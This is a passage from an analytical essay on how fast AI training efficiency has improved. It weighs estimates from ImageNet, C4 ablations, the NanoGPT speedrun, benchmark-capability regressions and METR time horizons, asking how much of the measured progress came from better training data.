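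Training times are harder to compare across editions of the benchmark. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the earlier competition, reports a time budget of 63,008 seconds for the ResNet-50 task. The 2026 edition has the same error target and a budget of 49,918 seconds, about a fifth less. But the organisers had moved from eight older chips to four newer ones and recalibrated the budgets, so the reduction doesn't show that training methods improved.

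Some recent gains come from presenting the same images differently. *Hybrid Dual-Batch and Cyclic Progressive Learning for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) reports that starting with smaller versions of the images cut the time to train a ResNet-18 on ImageNet by 34.8%, from 33,975 to 22,161 seconds. On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, the reduction was only 10.1%. This suggests that the gain from a non-data improvement can depend on which dataset is used, even if that dataset is held fixed.

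Other gains draw on data from outside ImageNet. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (2025) combines recent techniques to train a 130-million-parameter image generator to an FID of 3.49 in 400,000 steps. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. An earlier method needed four million steps and a much larger model to reach 5.9. One of the techniques, representation alignment, usually trains the generator to match the internal features of another vision model. If that model learned from a larger collection, the generator benefits from images outside ImageNet, even though its own training set is nominally fixed.

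### Does the match with language mean that data add little?

The regression for vision gives a doubling time of 8.95 months, and the preprint by Ho and colleagues gives 8.4 months for language. Most of the classifiers were trained on the same images throughout, while the text used to train language models changed a lot. The similar doubling times could be taken to mean that changing the data makes little difference, and so that better text contributed little to progress in language.

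Published work often presents the two rates together without drawing this conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the 44-fold gain in vision and the eight-month halving time in language as examples of the same trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) converts the two regression estimates to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.99 a year and pools them with two others. But the language rate may include gains from better text that are largely missing from the vision rate.

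The inference can be put as a formula. If non-data progress were equally fast in both fields, the vision estimate would be the non-data doubling time for language. From T_non-data = T/(1 − s), data's share of progress in language would then be

s = 1 − T_language/T_vision

The estimates reported so far give very different shares:

| Doubling time in vision | Share if language takes 8.4 months | Share if language takes 6.1 months |
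|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months (fast end of the regression's interval) | −137% | −72% |
| 8.95 months (regression) | 6% | 32% |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 48% | 62% |
| 25.40 months (slow end of the regression's interval) | 67% | 76% |

Data appears to have added little in only one of these combinations, which uses the preprint's language estimate that Ho and colleagues later revised to 6.1 months. With the revised figure and the more direct measurement for vision, data would account for most of the progress. The language estimates also have wide intervals, which the table leaves out. Two central estimates of about eight or nine months don't show that the underlying rates are equal when each could be off by a factor of two.

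The assumption of equal non-data progress has little support either. Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a system from three years earlier, to reach the same quality of English-to-French translation. Efficiency therefore doubled about every six months, compared with every 16 months for images. They don't report whether both systems trained on the same sentences, so better data might explain some of the difference. If none of it came from data, language methods improved much faster than image methods during those years.

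New architectures could easily have mattered more in one field than in the other. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the log efficiency gain they measured in language models at 2023 compute levels to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. For images, a transformer can be a poor choice when compute is limited. Karpathy found that a miniature vision transformer performed badly when he gave it the same compute as the 1989 digit network.

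Language and computer vision may also differ in how much progress a given amount of research produces. Tadepalli lists estimates by Ho and Whitfill in which each doubling of research input yields 1.89 doublings of efficiency in language (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 in computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). The ranges overlap, and the language figure may include gains from data. Still, these estimates give no reason to expect that progress from sources other than data is the same in both fields.

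Ho and colleagues don't report how many of their language models were trained on text collected from the web, so it is also unclear how much the training data changed across that sample. If few were, both regressions largely describe progress on fixed datasets. Similar doubling times would then be unsurprising and would provide no information about the value of filtered web text or synthetic data, much of which came later.

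The two regressions count repeated training examples differently. In vision, compute includes every pass over the images, whereas the main fit for language ignores repeats. Ho and colleagues found 3.0 months when they included repeats, and comparing that with 8.95 months would give data a share of 66%. The 3.0-month figure is doubtful, but the close match between the fields evidently depends on how researchers count repeats.

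The contrast between the two studies' results is weak evidence that better text drove progress. Over three-quarters of algorithmic progress in vision, where the pictures mostly stayed the same, acts like extra compute, while nearly all of it in language, where the text may have improved, appears in the data term. These results are hard to compare because the vision equation has a compute term and the language equation has parameters and tokens instead. A method that needs fewer passes over the same examples counts as compute-augmenting in the vision equation, but the language equation has no compute term to assign it to. The split in language is also too unstable to support the contrast.

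ImageNet shows that a large residual can arise without better data, since better methods produced most or all of a 44-fold gain in seven years. To find out whether this is also true of language, researchers have to train old and new language models on the same text.

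## How much progress is left in language models when the training data are held fixed?

Gundlach and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on samples of the same corpus, a public collection of filtered web text called C4, and used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for both. In small runs, the newer methods needed about eight times less compute than the older ones. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 raises the gain to 3,360×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues calculated from the historical record. These figures come from the 2026 revision of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, but some commentary still uses the different figures from the first version.

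### Small changes on one corpus

The small runs were ablations, each replacing one component of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters with an older alternative. After each swap, Gundlach and colleagues retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on C4 text. That is an easy target, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200, but it was the lowest loss that every altered model could reach.

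| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | under 1.05 |

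These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four of the newer choices at once. Multiplying the gains from the single swaps predicts that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying. The researchers compare a single swap to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

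The size of the error from multiplying single ablations depends on the method of comparison. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the four transformer changes may interfere with each other less than the main figures suggest. Either way, anyone who multiplies single ablations and attributes the rest of historical progress to data will underestimate data's contribution.

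A gain of 7.9× spread over 2012 to 2023 is only about 1.2× a year, or a doubling time of 44 months. Gundlach and colleagues add rough values from the literature for mixture-of-experts designs, tokenizers and datasets, which brings the small-scale total to about 76×. The regression estimate of 22,000× is still about 290 times as large.

### A lead that grows with compute

To see whether larger runs could account for the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted a curve to the best loss at each compute budget C:

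L − 1.9 = A × C^−a

The 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss on C4. A larger exponent a means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. They obtained 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes made after 2017 help by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM falls further behind as the target loss gets lower. The modern transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

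The exponents also determine how fast the transformer's lead grows. If an LSTM and a retro transformer reach the same loss, the LSTM's compute is proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 0.089/0.067, or about 1.33. The lead is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.33, roughly the cube root. A thousandfold increase in the transformer's compute makes the lead about ten times as large. Every model was trained on the same text, so better data can't explain the growing lead.

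An improvement whose value changes with compute is called scale-dependent. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson and colleagues had already separated "compute-dependent" advances from "compute-independent" ones and tested the distinction on small models of two sizes. They estimated that moving from LSTMs to transformers was worth 20 to 50× for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a somewhat higher figure, about 77×, at 2017 compute budgets.

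They then extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and divide the gain into three factors:

- 352× for the move from LSTMs to transformers
- 3.7× for a better balance between parameters and tokens
- 2.6× for everything else, including 2× taken from the literature for mixture-of-experts designs

The second factor is a change in how developers were advised to spend extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of it go into larger models, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 that parameters and tokens be increased equally. Like the move to transformers, this change is more valuable in larger runs. Before rounding, the three factors multiply to 3,360×, and the first two account for 88% of that on a log scale. The full 3,360× works out at 2.1× a year, or a doubling time of about 11 months.

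### The missing factor of 6.5

The remaining gap is 6.5× (22,000 divided by 3,360). Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from data selection, errors in their exponents, better tokenizers or many small innovations they didn't test.

The 6.5× gap is not necessarily all due to data. If it were, data would account for 19% of the 22,000× on a log scale, and the T/(1 − s) rule would lengthen an eight-month doubling time to just under ten months. The first version of the paper had extrapolated to 6,930×, which left a gap of 3.2×. A reader of that version concluded in an online discussion that, read naively, the paper limited data's contribution to a factor of three over eleven years. A co-author replied that they do not claim data must make up the gap. The gap then doubled in the revision, although nobody had run a new experiment on data.

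The extrapolation spans a factor of some 65,000 in compute. It runs from the largest transformer run, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, to the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value. The total gain then ranges from 485×, which leaves a gap of 45× to Ho and colleagues' estimate, to 35,860×, which exceeds that estimate and leaves no gap for methods to explain. By interpolation between these results, a change of about 0.005 in one exponent would remove the 6.5× gap.

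The LSTM exponent is less certain than the transformer exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Removing dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so their results depended a good deal on how they tuned the models. If better tuning also made the LSTM's curve steeper, the transformer's lead at 2023 budgets would shrink and the unexplained gap would widen.

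The other side of the division is no firmer, because the gap depends heavily on which of Ho and colleagues' central estimates one uses:

| Doubling time in the regression (months) | Total gain, 2014 to 2023 | Gap after dividing by 3,360 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | 7,400 | 2.2 |
| 7.5 | 22,000 | 6.5 |
| 6.1 | 210,000 | about 60 |

Gundlach and colleagues also describe the 22,000× figure as covering 2012 to 2023. Doubling every eight months for those eleven years would give about 93,000×, and the gap would be 28×.

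The 3.7× gain from rebalancing parameters and tokens may also not belong in the comparison. The equation of Ho and colleagues contains parameters and tokens separately, so it already predicts a lower loss for a model with a better balance between them. To the extent that the equation is right, its residual excludes this gain. Removing it from the experimental total leaves about 900× and a gap of 24×.

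The value for mixture-of-experts designs could narrow the gap instead. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with estimates of the gain well above 2×, one of 7× for runs of 10²² FLOP and one of 20× for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. Using 7× would reduce the gap to 1.9×, and using 20× would eliminate it. This matters for the historical comparison only if enough of the models in the regression used the design.

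The two estimates use different test text. Ho and colleagues' residual can include gains from adding Wikipedia to the training set, but the C4 total cannot. Gundlach and colleagues left two factors out of their 3,360×: a published estimate of up to 3× for better datasets, which they considered too uncertain, and 1.68× for tokenizers. Including both could raise the total to about 17,000×, close to 22,000×, but many other adjustments could also close the gap, so the agreement is weak evidence for either value.

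### How an old innovation can look like steady progress

Gains that grow with scale could also explain the residual, without better data or a steady supply of new methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a LessWrong essay, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 model sizes and 10N times as efficient at 2025 sizes, and nobody improved the algorithm in between. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency would still seem to have risen tenfold in seven years, or nearly 40% a year.

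The experimental figures give a similar history. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year. The cube root of 4.1 is 1.6, so a transformer that never changed would extend its lead over the LSTM by about 60% a year. Starting from 77× in 2017, that gives:

| Year | Compute relative to 2017 | Lead over an LSTM | Lead over a 2017 transformer |
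|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
| 2019 | 17 | 200 | 1 |
| 2021 | 280 | 500 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4,800 | 1,300 | 1 |

The same models show fast exponential progress or none, depending on which older design they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with transformers that use a mixture of experts. The advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2×.

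Whether this mistake occurs depends on the regression's equation. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation uses the same exponents for recurrent networks and transformers. If transformers improve faster with scale, the fitted exponents will be too low for them, and large transformers will do better than the equation predicts from their size. Since most of these models are recent, the date coefficients can absorb the difference. An equation fitted only to transformers could estimate their steeper curve directly and would avoid much of the problem. In the historical sample, though, versions with changing exponents predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred one, so these data can't show how much of the residual arose this way.

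In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho names data quality and a few scale-dependent changes as possible sources of most measured progress, and says that earlier work mostly failed to account for either. If the progress came mainly from transformers, one of the scale-dependent changes, it should shrink once compute stops growing, even if researchers remain as productive as before. Better text, however, could keep improving models of a fixed size.

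But the two can also overlap, because the benefit of better text may depend on scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps small runs but becomes harmful with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, cite work in which choosing the right examples made the loss fall faster than a power law. The C4 experiments show that changing the architecture can change the exponent with the data held fixed, but they don't rule out that changing the data could also change it.

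### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun records progress on fixed text without extrapolation. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entrants train on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out part of it. They may change the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and the code. The contest grew out of Andrej Karpathy's project to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

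| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| Around October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 32 |

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 82 records up to April 2026 and a total speed-up of 33×. Speed rose about 6× a year, doubling every four and a half months, which is much faster than any estimate from C4. Most of the speed-up came in the first eight months, when speed doubled about every two months. Since January 2025, entrants have cut the time by another 57% through many small improvements, none larger than 8%, and speed has doubled about once a year.

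Early entrants were mostly applying several years of published research to a design from 2019, so the early pace doesn't show how fast researchers were making discoveries. In an earlier note, METR (2026) classified each record by whether its main idea was invented for the contest, adapted from other work or imported unchanged. Most early records used adapted or imported ideas. There were a few important exceptions, such as Muon, an optimiser that was invented for the third record and later adopted by other developers.

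Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the C4 study, therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, he estimates that the compute needed fell by about 1.6× a year, halving roughly every 17 months. He finds this remarkably close to the 1.58× a year that he interpolates from the C4 study for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, though that comparison uses the first version's figures. The two estimates agree less well for the years they share, 2019 to 2023, when the C4 study predicts a gain of 2.85× and the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77×. He suspects that some speedrun tricks don't work in larger models and that the C4 study missed some innovations.

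### How much of the speed comes from the hardware

The contest measures time, so an entrant can win by using the chips more efficiently without reducing the number of operations. A regression on training compute would not count that as algorithmic progress. Gundlach had two AI systems estimate the training compute of each record from its documentation. By those estimates, changes that didn't reduce the number of operations made training only about 1.1× faster over the whole contest, and nearly all the rest of the speedup came from needing fewer operations.

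That figure looks a little low. An upgrade to PyTorch, the software library that entrants use, made training about 9% faster in 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by one of the record holders, describes the fall from three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds and roughly estimates the time each change saved. The machine-learning savings add up to 19 seconds and the engineering savings to 9. If engineering supplied a third of the improvement, it made training about 1.08× faster in those few months. Together with the PyTorch upgrade, that already makes nearly 1.2×.

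The correction makes little difference to the rate. Even if better use of the hardware had contributed 2× in total, the remaining gain of about 15× over seven years would be 1.5× a year, with a doubling time of 21 months. Gains from better hardware use are also limited, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

The contest's optimiser track avoids the problem by counting training steps instead of seconds. Entrants can change the optimiser, schedules, initial values and some settings, but not the network or the text. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in about two weeks, using some 10,000 training runs. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers later tests of 18 AI models, and its best result is 2,726 steps, 9% fewer than the human record. Those gains show that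 the optimiser still had room for improvement, but two bursts of automated search don't give a meaningful yearly rate.

### How far the contest represents the field

Even with a fixed corpus, developers can change what a model trains on at each step. One change in the record holder's account saved about three seconds by giving each chip the first 2,048 tokens of many different documents instead of long stretches from a few. The model then trained on more varied text at each step and never started in the middle of a document. The change added no text, so the saving counts as non-data progress here, but developers of large models might well call the change data engineering.

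Entrants also tune their recipes to one model size and one target. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. But Gundlach found similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly larger in the smaller models. None of the innovations seems to depend strongly on scale. The contest may therefore provide little evidence about changes like the move to transformers, which entrants assumed from the start.

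The yearly rate also depends on how much work people put in. METR estimates that all the records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of human labour, roughly one person's working year. This is a rough estimate based on interviews with two contributors and an AI system's reading of the code, and it leaves out the research that entrants borrowed. Still, the contest involved so little labour that progress could have been much faster or slower with a different number of participants.

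The measurements with training data held fixed vary widely. The last row comes from Patel and Han's comparison of successive model recipes in *pretraining progress is mostly data*.

| Measurement with the training data fixed | Gain | Gain per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, small runs, 2012 to 2023 | 7.9× | 1.2× | 44 |
| C4, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 3,360× | 2.1× | 11 |
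| Speedrun, spread over 2019 to 2026 | about 30× | 1.6× | 17 |
| Speedrun, January 2025 to April 2026 | 2.3× | 2.0× | 12 |
| Model recipes at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 3.7× | 1.24× | 39 |

All five rates are slower than the regression's eight-month doubling time. We would expect this if better data had contributed to the regression's residual, but scale and the choice of starting point change these rates by a factor of four even when the data are the same. For example, the 2012 starting point includes the move to transformers, while the recipes start with GPT-2 and so exclude it.

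Gundlach tried to estimate what better text would add to the speedrun's gain. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, with fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Gundlach thinks it plausible that the original training run processed about 100 billion tokens. Including this tenfold reduction in tokens would raise the total gain from about 30× to 300×, and the yearly rate from 1.6× to 2.2×. But part of the reduction comes from avoiding repetition, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 for many passes over a small dataset. He suspects that better text quality accounts for only 2 to 4×, which is 12 to 24% of the 300× on a log scale. Even that gain may be specific to HellaSwag, because FineWeb-Edu may be closer to what this benchmark tests.

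## What do regressions on benchmark scores assume about datasets?

Gundlach's allowance for better text in the speedrun is based on HellaSwag scores, and a different test might have given a different allowance. The yearly estimates could also depend on the choice of test. Ho and colleagues measured progress by perplexity on old test texts, but several newer estimates use scores on exam questions, coding tasks and other benchmarks. The central values of the newer estimates range from about 3× to about 60× a year. None of them holds the training data fixed over time, and a change in data that hardly affects perplexity can greatly raise benchmark scores.

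### Wikipedia text and exam questions

Suppose a developer replaces a tenth of a model's web text with worked solutions to mathematics problems and changes nothing else. The model will probably get better at mathematics questions. Its perplexity on WikiText may not fall, because Wikipedia contains few worked solutions, and could even rise a little because the model was trained on less ordinary prose. A regression on perplexity would then show no progress, while one on mathematics scores would show a lot. Adding Wikipedia to the training text cut the rebuilt GPT-3's perplexity on WikiText by about a third, but it probably wouldn't help as much with algebra.

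Regressions on benchmark scores probably hide a larger contribution from data than regressions on perplexity do, because developers have lately put much effort into text that resembles the tasks they want models to do. This is an inference from what developers do, not a measurement.

Faster progress on benchmarks than on perplexity isn't enough to show that better data caused the difference. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained text predictor to follow instructions and reason. The perplexity regression leaves out this stage, which involves both new data and new methods. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, and measures of training compute don't include it.

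### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Any single benchmark is informative for only a few years. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the best models of 2025 would nearly all get full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho's team at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind puts models and benchmarks on one scale with the equation

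score of model m on benchmark j = σ(α_j × (C_m − D_j))

C_m is the model's capability, D_j is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_j sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ImageNet regression, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. Only differences on the scale matter, so the team fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 from March 2023 then has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has one of 2.65.

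This step uses no information about compute, dates or datasets. If better text makes a model answer more questions correctly, C_m goes up.

C_m is a single number, so it doesn't show what kind of text helped a model. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models show the reverse pattern. The team considers this weak evidence that companies optimise for different tasks, and choosing training data is one obvious way to do that. Because C_m averages over such strengths, better coding data raises a model's C_m in proportion to the weight of coding tests in the collection.

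### What the slope excludes and the intercept keeps

The second step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the capability that compute doesn't explain. If b rises by Δb in a year, a model needs less compute, F′, to reach the same C. Setting k × ln F′ + b + Δb equal to k × ln F + b gives

F / F′ = exp(Δb / k)

Ho's team sets k to 0.168, the average slope of the three LLaMA families, and uses it to calculate b for every model with known compute. Among non-distilled models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, a doubling time of 4.6 months.

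To see where the data went, write b as b_data + b_alg. Both parts are constant within a family, so differences between one company's text and another's can't distort k. But the rise in b comes from comparing models from different years and companies, and the result contains both parts:

exp(Δb / k) = exp(Δb_data / k) × exp(Δb_alg / k)

If data supplied half of the 0.297, data and methods would each contribute about 2.4× a year, and if data supplied all of it, data would account for the whole 6×. Data's share can't be estimated from the LLaMA families, because the training text doesn't change within any of them.

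The paper's estimate of progress depends on the family slopes. In an appendix, the team instead drew one line through all the models with known compute and got a k of 0.22. Models with more compute tend to be newer and have better recipes, so this line attributes some of the benefit of better text and methods to compute. Estimated progress among the most capable models then falls to 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 6.5×.

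Adding the release date to a pooled regression has the opposite effect, raising the estimate to 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. The coefficient on the date is 0.37, which implies a slope for compute of only about 0.12. The estimated benefit of extra compute therefore nearly halves when the equation includes the date. Ho's team attributes this to the correlation between compute and algorithmic improvement, the same collinearity that affects the perplexity regression.

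### Three families, three rates

The family slopes avoid that problem, but they disagree with one another:

| Family that supplies the slope | k | Rise in b per year | Gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The result is so sensitive because k enters the calculation twice. Let c be the yearly rise in capability and f the yearly growth of ln F. Then Δb = c − kf, and the yearly gain is

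exp(c/k − f)

If k is smaller, b accounts for more of the rise in capability, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. The values in the table fit this formula if capability rose by about 0.61 a year among these models and compute grew nearly sixfold.

Ho's team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it. Distillation could explain the slope. If the smaller models in a family learn from the largest one's outputs, they score too well for their own compute, which makes the line through the family too flat and the estimated rate of progress too high. But as far as the team knows, Meta did not distil the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models.

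The team also measured progress in efficiency itself by following the models with the highest b at each date instead of those with the highest C. The central estimate rises to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. A model with unusually well-chosen data is more likely to appear on this second frontier, since good data raise b directly. But a good architecture has the same effect, so this doesn't show that data caused the higher estimate.

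### Did developers prepare for the tests?

Ho's team checked whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks inflates the scores. It called a benchmark "optimized-for" if a leading developer had publicly reported a result on it. It then estimated capabilities separately from the optimized-for benchmarks and the rest, using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards so that the two groups were of similar difficulty. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result isn't statistically significant.

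A difference of 0.12 on the capability scale is small, but with k at 0.168 it is equivalent to doubling compute, since exp(0.12/0.168) is 2.0. On a benchmark with a slope as gentle as WinoGrande's, doubling compute would raise a score of 50% only to about 53%. If exam-like text raised all of a model's scores on such benchmarks from 50% to 60%, the change would be equivalent in the equation to an elevenfold increase in compute. The figure is smaller for benchmarks with steeper slopes, but modest improvements in scores can still become large efficiency gains.

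The check also misses some of the effects data could have. If developers add exam-style questions on many subjects, scores may rise equally on the benchmarks they report and on those they don't. The difference between the two groups would be zero, but the added text would still raise b. Researchers can adjust for such preparation, but none of the benchmark estimates discussed here does so.

### The cheapest model at each score

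Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher takes a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds the first model to reach it. Scher then follows the models that reached at least that score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Each score gives its own rate:

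| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7× |

The median over all the scores is 16× a year. A weighted average on a log scale, with weights that Scher chose, gives 57×, the source of the "60×" in the title. This average depends heavily on the score of 45 and would be about 25× without it. The trend for that score starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. Scher acknowledges that nobody discovered an order-of-magnitude efficiency gain in that week. Overall, Scher expects 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

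The method does not control for data. Filtering, synthetic text, distillation, architecture and reasoning training all count as progress if they let a model trained with less compute reach the same score. Scher defends this because the aim is to measure catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Developers catch up partly by using existing models to train later ones, so excluding distilled models would leave out some of that progress. Progress at the frontier is a different quantity, since a developer trying to exceed every existing model has no stronger model to learn from.

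That is a fair defence of the estimate as a measure of catch-up, but distillation makes the estimate a poor guide to progress in algorithms, especially because the method selects the model trained with the least compute at each score. A single distilled model can therefore set the line, whereas a few would have a limited effect on an average over all models. For the score of 25, the line starts with Llama 3.1 405B, and an important later point is a version of EXAONE 4.0 with 1.2 billion parameters, less than 1/300 as many. A commenter who had examined the line said they had no idea how that model did so well.

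Scher also compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B was trained with about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, was trained with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher on the index with reasoning turned on. That is an elevenfold reduction in compute, or about 46× a year. But the two models were very close in capability before post-training, so much of the newer model's lead seems to come from post-training, where the data and the method change together.

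With other choices of data, Scher got rates mostly between 10× and 100× a year. For example, using only models with confident compute estimates gives a median of 13× and a weighted average of 47×. A critic in the comments thought the method overstated progress but, when asked for a forecast, predicted a thirteenfold fall in the compute needed for one score over the following year. Scher predicted a twentyfold fall, so they disagreed more about what the rate meant than about how large it was.

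### Progress measured by the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizon as their outcome. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. Both the horizon and OpenAI's spending of compute on research and training have grown at roughly steady exponential rates. From this growth, and a model in which compute spent on experiments drives algorithmic progress, they derive that the horizon Y is a power law of effective compute A × C, where A is an efficiency multiplier and C is now training compute:

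ln Y = constant + γ × (ln A + ln C)

Efficiency then grows at the rate

d ln A/dt = (1/γ) × d ln Y/dt − d ln C/dt

This has the same form as c/k − f in the capability estimate, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of the capability score. They estimate γ at 0.454, so a model with ten times the compute and the same recipe can do tasks nearly three times as long. Efficiency grows 3.5× a year (1.265 on a log scale), with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37× (0.667 to 3.614).

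Whitfill and colleagues estimate the slope from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which they describe as having minimal distillation or changes in data quality. Ho's team apparently judged Qwen 2.5 differently, since it includes that family only when it stops excluding distilled models. If Whitfill and colleagues are wrong about Qwen, their slope may be too flat and their estimate of progress too high. For example, if the horizon doubled every seven months and compute grew 3.9× a year, their slope (γ) of 0.454 would give their estimate of 3.5× a year for efficiency growth. A slope of 0.55 would give only about 2.2×.

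Because the Llama 3.1 models were all trained on the same corpus, data quality can't explain the differences between them, but the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. The slope therefore mixes the benefit of compute with the effect of a changing balance between parameters and tokens. Whitfill and colleagues correct for this by using Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to estimate how much compute a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss. The correction improves the fit of a common slope, raising R² from 0.906 to 0.949. Ho's team uses uncorrected compute.

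The correction can't remove data progress from A, because Whitfill and colleagues estimate growth over time from models that were not all trained on the same corpus. They include all the non-Chinese models in METR's collection that have compute estimates. As in the capability estimate, only the comparison within model families, which measures the benefit of compute, controls for data.

Developers can train for METR's software tasks as well as for exam questions, although adding multiple-choice questions to the training data isn't enough. They can train on similar tasks, such as repairing code in an automated practice environment. The slope also depends partly on exam scores, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizons of the Qwen models from benchmark results. They measured those of the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, although less carefully than METR's evaluations normally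 require.

### The teacher's compute

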